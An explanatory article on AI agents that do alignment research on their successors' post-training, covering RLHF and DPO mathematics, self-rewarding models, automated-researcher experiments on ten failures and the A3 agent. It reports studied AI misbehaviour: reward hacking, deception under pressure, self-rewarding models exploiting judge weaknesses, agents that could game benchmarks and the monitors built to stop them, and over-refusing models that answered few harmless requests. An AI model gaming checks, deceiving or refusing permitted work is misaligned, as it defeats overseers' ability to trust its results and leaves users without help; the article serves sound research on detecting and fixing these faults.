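# AI agents that do alignment research on the post-training of their successors

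## Post-training and how one model's work reaches the next

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training, which is everything after that, turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The field of AI alignment tries to make such systems behave as people intend, and much of its practical work consists of changes to post-training.

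AI agents have begun to do some of this work. An agent is a language model that can use tools to search the literature, write code and run experiments over many steps. An alignment research agent uses these tools to make another model behave better, by producing datasets, scoring models and training recipes. A developer can use these directly to train the next model, the successor, which may then take over the research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors. This amounts to recursive self-improvement if each improvement makes the next one easier or larger, which depends on what post-training can change in a model, and how.

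### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an open model that has gone through post-training, gave the name and the years in office and stopped.

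The first step towards the second kind of answer is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer continues next-token training on example conversations but computes the loss only on the replies, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. The number of examples has grown from about 10,000 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, to about a million for Tülu 3, most of them machine-written, and 9.01 million for *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe.

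Fine-tuning on examples shows the model what to imitate and nothing of what to avoid. Preference data fills that gap with two answers to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. To turn such labels into a training signal, the developer fits a reward model, usually the fine-tuned language model itself with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ have scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ is

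$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Take scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The formula gives 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the labelled winner. Here that loss is 0.31 if the label agrees with the scores and 1.31 if it disagrees, so the pairs that contradict the current scores pull on them hardest. Whoever writes the labels therefore has a firm grip on the scores.

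In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever strange text the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

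Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model it started from. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that $\pi$ writes, of the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$; it is zero when the two models agree. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the term: it keeps the model among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution to the problem is

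$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the trained model prefers the better answer by 2.7 to 1; with $\beta = 0.1$, by about 22,000 to 1. An answer to which the starting model gives no probability at all stays at zero whatever its reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, makes the same point without the algebra: reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

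Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that the developer can apply directly to the language model, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other:

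$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, if training makes the preferred answer about 148 times likelier than at the start and the other answer 148 times less likely, the implicit reward difference is 1, which gives the 73% from the earlier example. DPO goes from labelled pairs to a changed model in one step, which is convenient for a research agent with a small budget, although Lambert observes that methods with full reinforcement learning still prevail despite their cost.

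Newer recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program, rather than a model of human preferences, checks the answer to a mathematics or coding task. *Rufus-Air* has eight stages: SFT, three rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, code and instruction-following, three more on tool use, and a last one on human preferences for open-ended answers that no program can check. Other developers train specialist models and merge them into one. *What Broke & Why* notes that work on verifiable tasks often skips preference tuning. So there is no single stage at which alignment data enters, and some recipes lack preference tuning, the most obvious one.

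Developers run these stages repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how they typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets its specification. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says of the classic three-stage pipeline that developers in production keep revising the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models. These repeated revisions give an agent's work many chances to enter the pipeline.

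### Prosaic alignment

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described "prosaic" artificial general intelligence, a system that could match human behaviour but was built with known learning methods and no new insight into how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align such systems by improving the training methods in use today. Christiano argued for it partly because researchers could start at once and few details of the eventual system seemed to matter yet. He also reported the opposing view, common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that such systems probably can't be aligned and that alignment would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

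Prosaic work produces results that post-training can use directly. Preference pairs are a file that a training run reads, a reward model is a component of the run, and a recipe describes the run. A theorem about idealised agents, or the discovery that some pattern in a network's activity accompanies lying, can't be used until someone converts it into data, an objective or an edit to the network. Researchers have done this with work on the internal direction that governs refusals, which they turned into a way of editing models. An agent that does prosaic work can skip this extra step, which may need the kind of judgement that is hard to automate.

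### How models came to supply the training signal

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, used a model to do part of the labelling. People wrote a list of principles, called the constitution. In the first half of the method, as Lambert describes it, a model drafts an answer, revises it to fit one of the principles, and repeats this several times. The developer then fine-tunes a model on the final version. In the second half, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and its choices serve as preference data for ordinary reinforcement learning. Anthropic called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

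The use of AI preference labels spread in large part because of their price. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more and a label from a frontier model less than a cent. He does not think AI labels have replaced human ones. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased, so the same unintended preference can affect an entire dataset. In Constitutional AI, people still chose the principles and designed the training, while the model read and judged the responses.

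In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* proposed automating the researcher as well. It announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date, and gave it four years to find a way of controlling systems much smarter than people. Existing methods rely on human supervision, and people will not be able to supervise such systems reliably, so OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align superintelligence iteratively. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Work on the idea continued elsewhere, and Anthropic called the agents in its 2026 experiments "automated alignment researchers".

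Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that human labels limit the quality of the reward signal and that a frozen reward model cannot improve during training. They therefore used one model both to answer prompts and to judge the answers. Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt, then scored them under a different prompt. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and used DPO on those pairs to train the next version, which repeated the process. Over three rounds, the model improved at both following instructions and judging answers. The final version beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following leaderboard.

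Later work found limits to self-rewarding. The training rewards the model for better answers but not directly for better judging. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), if the judge stops improving, the feedback saturates and the model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The successor method, Meta-Rewarding, adds a third role in which the model grades its own judgments. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods did poorly on mathematics and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead. A theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), analyses a simplified version in which the reward is the probability the model already gives to its own answer. This reward concentrates the model on answers it already favours. That can help a model whose best answers are good but infrequent, though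 it is hard to see how it could correct a mistake the model makes with confidence.

### One round of the loop

In self-rewarding training, people decide what to measure and how to train, and the model supplies the scores. A research agent also makes those decisions. The work this involves is easiest to see in a real example. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tracked down sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3, a fully open model. They did the work themselves, but we can imagine an agent doing it instead.

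The agent first tests how often the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one on multiple-choice questions when the user objects with something like "That's wrong!" Blank and colleagues used 1,000 questions and 11 objections of varying force. In the versions of OLMo 3 saved after each stage, the rate of switching is 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stays about the same after RLVR, the last stage. The agent therefore knows to look at DPO.

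Reading the preference data does little to explain why the trained model wrongly gives way to users. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. Just 11 of them contain a user's factual correction, and the model wrongly gives way in none of those. The tendency comes from the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gives way to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO trains on the difference between the two models, which includes this tendency even where the text shows no sign of it. To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone. The resulting model gave way 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time with the labels reversed.

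That result is strong evidence about the cause, but reversing the labels would be a poor remedy because it would teach the successor to prefer a much weaker model's answers on every subject. An agent could instead write new pairs in which the preferred reply keeps to the correct answer under pressure and the rejected reply abandons it. It could also change the recipe so that the other answers come from a wide mix of models, which in OLMo 3 produced less than half of the increase. It would then retrain, repeat the test and check that general ability has survived. If the result holds up, the developer uses the new pairs and recipe for the successor, which then becomes the agent that looks for the next fault.

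Chen, Wen and Kirchner have already had Claude-based agents post-train models against sycophancy and nine other faults, as described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

### What would make it recursive

A loop of this kind is recursive self-improvement only if several links hold, and any of them can break while the others stay sound.

An agent's work affects its successor only if it is used to train a model that people then use for research. A fix applied only to a small test model does not change the successor, and methods that work on small models do not always work in a real training run. When Anthropic tried its agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method.

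The work also has to make the successor better at research. Post-training can raise general ability: Lambert cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 in a second version that changed little besides the post-training. But alignment work aims to improve behaviour. A model that keeps to correct answers under pressure may be a somewhat better researcher, since an agent that drops a sound result whenever a colleague objects has wasted the experiment, but the rate at which a model gives way on multiple-choice questions does not measure how much better. Successors also usually improve at research because developers pretrain them with more data and computing power, so an observer could see a stronger agent in every round and wrongly credit the loop. The successor should therefore be compared with the one the developer would have had without the agent's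 contribution. If the two are equally good at research, the loop is automation, which may still produce safer models and so be very valuable, but does not make each round's agent a better researcher than it would otherwise have been.

For the gains to continue, each round must improve research ability at least as much as the round before. The feedback ratio is one round's gain divided by the previous round's, so gains grow when it is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. Chen and colleagues suggest why alignment research in particular might slow down. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took about half an hour to train and the tests were fixed. Harder faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and testing each idea would then take many long runs.

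## How research agents search for safer training recipes

An agent that looks for better training recipes by trial and error can try far more of them than people can check, so it needs a score that is hard to raise by luck or trickery. Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They also had a safety reason for this choice. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that on tasks people find hard to judge, research agents may produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A benchmark result can settle whether a fix works, but only if the benchmark is sound, so much of the experiment's design deals with ways a score could rise without the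 model becoming safer.

### One iteration

At the start of a run, four "librarian" agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web for earlier work. They divide the search into four topics: general safety-training methods, methods for the specific failure the run is meant to fix, the causes of that failure and the pitfalls of measuring it, and recent work in neighbouring areas. They record each method in a shared survey as a recipe, with the objective, steps and settings another agent would need to reproduce it.

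Five research agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising. Their briefing defines the failure and lists the names of the benchmarks, the target model's current scores and the rules, but contains no test questions. It also includes a warning that a held-out benchmark, which they never see, will follow.

The method that did best on deception shows what an agent does in one iteration. The target was Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It would state a fact correctly, then contradict it when the user offered a tip for a more welcome answer or when the prompt already contained a falsehood. The agent read the survey, the leaderboard and some fresh search results, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote up its top choice as a "mini-paper", a short document with the motivation, at least five references, the loss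 function, the data and the training settings. The software freezes this document before training so the agent can't fit its explanation to the result.

The agent proposed collecting Gemma's own answers to neutral questions and training Gemma to give the same answers under pressure. A model trained only on such examples might learn to contradict or ignore any text that accompanies a question, so the agent added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. Gemma had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. Other examples taught it to keep following harmless formatting instructions.

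Two monitors check each proposal before training. One reads the code and approves it only if the training data contains no benchmark material and no text written by the agent or by any model larger than the target model. Without that rule, an agent could ask Claude to write good answers and train the target model to copy them, and the gain would come from Claude's behaviour more than from the method. The other monitor compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the proposal if they differ, or if the paper omits a detail needed to repeat the work. Any later edit to the code cancels the approval.

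The approved program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre GPU. The agent then submits the trained model rather than a set of answers. A separate evaluator, whose files the agent has no permission to read, tests the model and returns only aggregate scores. The result goes to a leaderboard and, with a copy of the code, to a shared forum, so the other four agents can build on it. Each agent begins its next iteration in a fresh session, with a memory file of what it has tried and the resulting scores.

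### How the evaluator scores a method

For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator computes how much of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method has covered:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

Chen and colleagues call this the headroom closed. A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half of it, and a model that gets worse has a negative value. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean over all $n$ of them:

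$$G = \big(\text{closed}(b_1) \times \dots \times \text{closed}(b_n)\big)^{1/n}.$$

Suppose a method closes 50% of the headroom on one test, 80% on another and nothing on a third. The ordinary average would be 43%, but the geometric mean is zero because one factor is zero. The score is also zero if the result on any test falls below its starting point. If the third test improves to 10%, the score becomes $(0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3}$, or 34%. Improving the weakest test then raises the score most. Another ten percentage points there would bring it to 43%, while ten more on the strongest test would bring it only to 36%.

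A capability gate also disqualifies a method, whatever its safety score, if the trained model does clearly worse on a sample of general-knowledge questions, school mathematics or instruction-following. The gate detects only large losses, and models trained with several of the winning methods did lose some ability.

### Results on the ten failures

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the best score rose on all ten failures. Every target was an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

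| Failure | What the tests look for | Target model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicting its own stated belief under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
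| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Covert or harmful acts for a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Claims that the given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers where the model does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
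| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The table doesn't reliably show which failures are easiest to fix in general, because the models and tests differ from row to row. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also picked the usable model with the most room to improve.

Five agents spent up to two days optimising scores on the tests, so a high score is weak evidence by itself. Each failure therefore had a held-out benchmark. For deception, the agents optimised scores on three parts of MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own belief under pressure. The held-out test was DeceptionBench, which gives the model other incentives to deceive. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out test.

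Chen and colleagues required each held-out test to probe the same mechanism as the optimised ones. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and a fix for one may not work on the other. For power seeking, the held-out test was a set of unseen games from one of the optimised benchmarks. So the fixes carry over to new questions and settings, but they may not address other causes of the same fault.

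Petri, an open-source auditing tool, provides a less predictable test. An auditor model invents a scenario and talks with the target for one, three or five turns, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. Chen and colleagues chose which method to audit using the held-out scores and based no choices on the Petri results, which makes Petri the cleanest of their tests. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

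The improvement in three-turn audits varied considerably. The score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, closing 86% of the gap to the best possible score, similar to the 79% closed on the benchmarks. The score for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7, closing only 28% of the gap, although the same method had closed 82% on MASK.

Chen and colleagues also audited some lower-ranked methods for these two failures. On deception, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, no worse than the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5, close to the winner's 2.1. These similar scores may mean that further gains on the benchmarks added little safety, that such small models could not become much safer, or that safety was still improving, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. The agents' own measure also improved slowly late in the search. Averaged over the ten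 runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run.

Because each method is a program, Chen and colleagues could rerun it on larger models. The gains on the held-out tests persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the original targets, including some from a different model family. For example, the agents found the power-seeking method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and it also worked on Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Phi-4 is still small compared with a frontier model, but in separate runs the agents worked on all ten failures at once in larger open models and in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

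### Why the agents need several tests

The agents did much worse at finding general fixes when they had only one benchmark to optimise. Chen and colleagues ran one team on prompt injection with a single test, Open Prompt Injection, and the team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom there. The same method closed 69.4% on InjecAgent, the held-out test, in which the injected instructions appear in a tool's output. On two tests from Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks from an online game, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, making the model worse on the first and hardly changing it on the second. The method therefore carried over to one of three unseen tests, and the agents could not have predicted which one from the score they were optimising.

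A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods in total, with each team optimising for a different refusal benchmark. The median agent's best method achieved 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the possible improvement on the three benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues tried each team's winning method on three held-out tests, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

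A model can also score well on a single test of refusal by refusing everything. On HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, the methods that a separate check rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the headroom, while those it accepted closed 28.6%. An agent that saw only the benchmark score would have ranked the rejected methods first. Some of the rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests.

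Such a search can work only if someone supplies several good tests of a failure before the agents begin. Chen and colleagues did a lot of that work by hand. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark, and kept it only if its labels were right, it differed from the other benchmarks and it drew out the behaviour in question.

### The comparison with human researchers

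Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each with a published paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea and following the same rules as the agents. A second expert reviewed each idea, and Chen and colleagues then implemented it and trained the target model with three random seeds.

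On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of search (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours). An agent costs about $4 an hour in inference, so running five agents for 6.4 hours costs about $130, excluding GPUs. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers never saw a result. Agents could read their scores and repair a method that failed on one benchmark. The researchers had no second attempt, and because scores were combined with a geometric mean, failing on one benchmark gave the whole idea a zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability gate and scored above zero. This may reflect the difficulty of getting a recipe right without running it more than the quality of the ideas.

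The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had measured scores that varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer would look about 13 points better than it was. The real noise may be smaller, and the held-out tests and audits guard against picking a method that was merely lucky, but the comparison with the human ideas uses the inflated scores.

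On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents captured 85% of the headroom, averaged over several runs, while six human ideas averaged 20%. But the agents' figure is based on only the best of many attempts in each run. The best methods were much closer, with Claude's 20% better than the best human idea, according to Anthropic. Both methods train Gemma to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The researcher concentrated the training on prompts where Gemma gave way, and the agent added its pairs of true and false statements. In this case, the agents seem to have gained more from refining an idea than from having a better one.

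*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is a revised version of the paper, whose original title claimed that the agents "reliably" mitigate failures. The new title is narrower, and the abstract calls the human methods "one-shot". That description is fair, and nobody has yet shown how the human researchers would do with two days, a GPU and a leaderboard.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether starting from a human researcher's idea helps the agents. The 30 runs that each began from one human idea ended with scores similar to those of 30 runs that did not. In another test, on jailbreaks, they gave each of a team's five agents a different human idea. The team explored more widely at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final score was no better.

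Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Every run began with the survey of published work, so the experiment measured what one more human idea adds for an agent that has already read many, possibly hundreds.

### What the agents changed

Most of the 1,601 methods used ordinary post-training techniques. Supervised fine-tuning was the main technique in 56% of them, and preference optimisation, usually DPO, was the main one in 28%. Another 14% used self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the output of a copy of itself that works under better conditions. Only two methods used reinforcement learning, which is hard to fit into half an hour on one GPU. In 63% of the methods, the agent also added a penalty for drifting from the original model or a portion of ordinary instruction data to protect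 general ability.

The training data came mainly from easily obtained sources. Templates filled in by a program appeared in 94% of methods, public datasets in 88% and the target model's own outputs in 74%. Just over half used matched pairs, such as the same question with and without pressure from the user, so that the model would learn the relevant difference rather than a surface cue. The training sets were small, with a median of about 300 examples for social bias and 2,800 for hallucination. On most failures, the better methods used no more data than the worse ones.

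Using the model's own outputs matters for training successors because a developer with the strongest available model has no stronger one to copy from. In these experiments, the small models could often already give the right answer, and training made them give it where they had previously failed to. That fits what is known about Gemma, which stated the facts correctly until someone pressed it. The same approach would not help where the model has no good answer to build on.

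For each failure, the agents mostly settled on the most common method in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of proposals used self-distillation on non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. The agents could change methods in response to the scores. For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they moved from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through.

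To test whether this narrowness was harmful, Chen and colleagues repeated two runs with a judge model that approved only proposals it found surprising. On sycophancy, the best score was 34%, compared with 23% for the ordinary run after a similar number of methods. On power seeking, both runs reached 41%. But in Petri audits, the surprising method was far safer than the ordinary one on power seeking and less safe on sycophancy, where it barely improved on no training. The ordinary search therefore misses some good methods, but a higher benchmark score did not show that the agents had found one.

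### Whether the objective or the data did the work

A training method combines an objective with a set of data, and an agent can work on either. Chen and colleagues separated the two on sycophancy, using Qwen3.5-2B. They repeated the search under three restrictions and compared the best results with the unrestricted run:

| What the agents could use | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, any data they could build | 4.5% |
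| Supervised fine-tuning, public datasets unchanged | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus a KL term, any data | 18.7% |
| No restriction | 26.4% |

Freedom over the data did little by itself. The agents could write templates and sample from the target model as they liked, and they still came last, although they proposed more methods than in any other run. (The difference between 4.5% and 6.0% is too small to mean much.) The large jump came from one addition to the objective, a KL term that pulls the model towards a frozen copy of itself. In one version that an agent added to the survey, the model in training, $\pi$, sees a prompt with pressure from the user, and the frozen copy, $\pi_0$, sees the same prompt without it. Training then minimises

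$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_{\text{pressured}}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

for each token of an answer that the model in training has written. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of one particular written answer. The KL term compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, so each example carries more information about how the model should respond.

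The best unrestricted method improved the frozen copy as well. It used activation steering, which adds or removes a fixed direction in a model's internal state while it runs. The agent found a direction associated with sycophancy, steered the copy away from it, and then trained the model to match the steered copy. In that run, 74% of the methods used activation steering.

The objective's effect varied by test. One test measures whether a model's feedback on a piece of writing depends on what the user thinks of it. Supervised fine-tuning closed about 40% of the headroom there, and the unrestricted method closed 67.7%. Another test, ELEPHANT, uses personal disputes in which the user may be in the wrong. On that test, supervised fine-tuning closed about 1%, the KL term 12.9% and the unrestricted method 33.3%. The third test in the sycophancy score checks whether a user's stated opinion sways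 a factual answer, which is close to the behaviour Blank and colleagues traced in OLMo 3. The score's formula implies that even the best method closed only about 8% of the headroom on this test, after more than 200 attempts by the agents.

These results come from one run per restriction, on one failure and one small model, and Chen and colleagues did not try the restricted methods on the held-out test or under Petri. Scores also vary considerably between runs. In another experiment on sycophancy, they removed parts of the agents' working environment and compared the scores after 150 methods. Agents with the full set-up reached 23.3%, and agents that could not see one another's results reached 17.1%. Without internet access, agents reached 29.4% if they had a prepared literature survey and 20.7% if they did not. Chen and colleagues warn that repeats of the same condition differ by more than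 these conditions differ from one another. The rise from 18.7% to 26.4% in the earlier comparison is about as large as the differences between these conditions, so it may also be noise. The rise from 4.5% to 18.7% is nearly twice as large, and it is more credible because 84% of the methods that passed the gate in that run used the KL term, as did the winner.

### A3, an agent that builds its own tests

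*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described the Automated Alignment Agent, an earlier system from the same Anthropic fellowship programme. It needs much less to start with, only one example of bad behaviour, which might come from an audit or from monitoring a deployed model. It then works out how widely the problem extends and trains the model on what it finds.

A data agent first forms a hypothesis about why the example succeeds. It then varies that hypothesis by changing one or two things at a time in the prompt's topic or structure. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 harmful queries and 20 benign counterparts, tests the target model on both, and uses the results to choose the next hypothesis. In the experiments, it ran ten iterations of five or six hypotheses each, then set aside some hypotheses that differed markedly from the rest as a final test.

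A fine-tuning agent then takes over. It can use only supervised fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original network unchanged. It searches over the learning rate, the size of the adapter, the number of passes through the data, the weight of each hypothesis and the share of ordinary post-training data. Zhang and colleagues told it to bring the failure rate below 5% and lose no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, while refusing or resisting as few benign queries as possible. Over 30 iterations, it logged every setting and result. Unlike Chen and colleagues' agents, which could rewrite the whole training program, A3 adjusts a fixed one.

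Zhang and colleagues tested A3, mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B, against sycophancy, political bias and "nesting" jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks in one prompt. On sycophancy, the trained model failed on 5.3% of the harmful queries in A3's own final test, just short of the goal, and was wrongly defensive on 1.1% of the benign ones. Its failure rate on an established public test of sycophancy fell from 68% to 42%. On a public test of political neutrality, the score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Capability scores stayed within their margins of error.

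The failure rate was 5% on A3's own test and 42% on a public one, a large difference. Some gap is expected because the tests differ, but A3 writes its test queries by the same process as its training data, and even deliberately unusual hypotheses will share something with the rest. Chen and colleagues avoided this by taking all their tests from outside and hiding one of them. However, their agents can't start until someone has built a set of benchmarks, while A3 can start on the day someone discovers a new failure.

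The public result also fits the finding about objectives. A fall from 68% to 42% closes 38% of the headroom. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning closed about as much on the feedback test, which is part of the same public evaluation, but barely improved results on the disputes in ELEPHANT. Zhang and colleagues report no second public test of sycophancy, so A3's fix might be equally uneven.

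A3 did less well on Llama-3.1-8B. That model lost general ability so easily that the agent used ordinary examples for 85% of the training data. This left only 15% for the fix, and sycophancy fell by just over 2 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues instead reused the settings that had worked for Qwen with a random mix of data, Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, dropped from 46% to 12%. They recommend mixing safety data into the main post-training run from the start instead of adding it to a finished model.

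## How research agents improve preference labels and reward models

Preference labels and reward models can remain useful after the model trained with them has been replaced. A developer can train the next model on the same preference data, or use one reward model to score any number of new answers. An improvement or a mistake in either therefore affects every later run that uses it. The preference pairs that trained OLMo 3 to give way to users would probably have the same effect on any similar model.

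Agents that work on the training signal often have no correct answers to check against. In the ten-failure study, public benchmarks provided correct answers, but with preference labels, the only judge available to decide which of two answers is better is often unreliable.

### Learning from a teacher that is often wrong

People who compare answers from a model more capable than themselves will sometimes pick the worse one. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a small version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A weak model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, labelled pairs of chat answers, and a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had to learn from those labels which answer in a pair is better. The weak model did better than chance but made many errors. Once trained, the stronger model can label preferences itself, so a good training method would give developers a better source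 of labels for other models.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{method}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}.$$

Here $a_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's accuracy, $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and $a_{\text{method}}$ is the student's accuracy when trained with the method under test. Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of pairs and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points, which is a PGR of 0.75. The PGR is negative if the student ends up less accurate than its teacher.

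Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. With the made-up accuracies above, these PGRs would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

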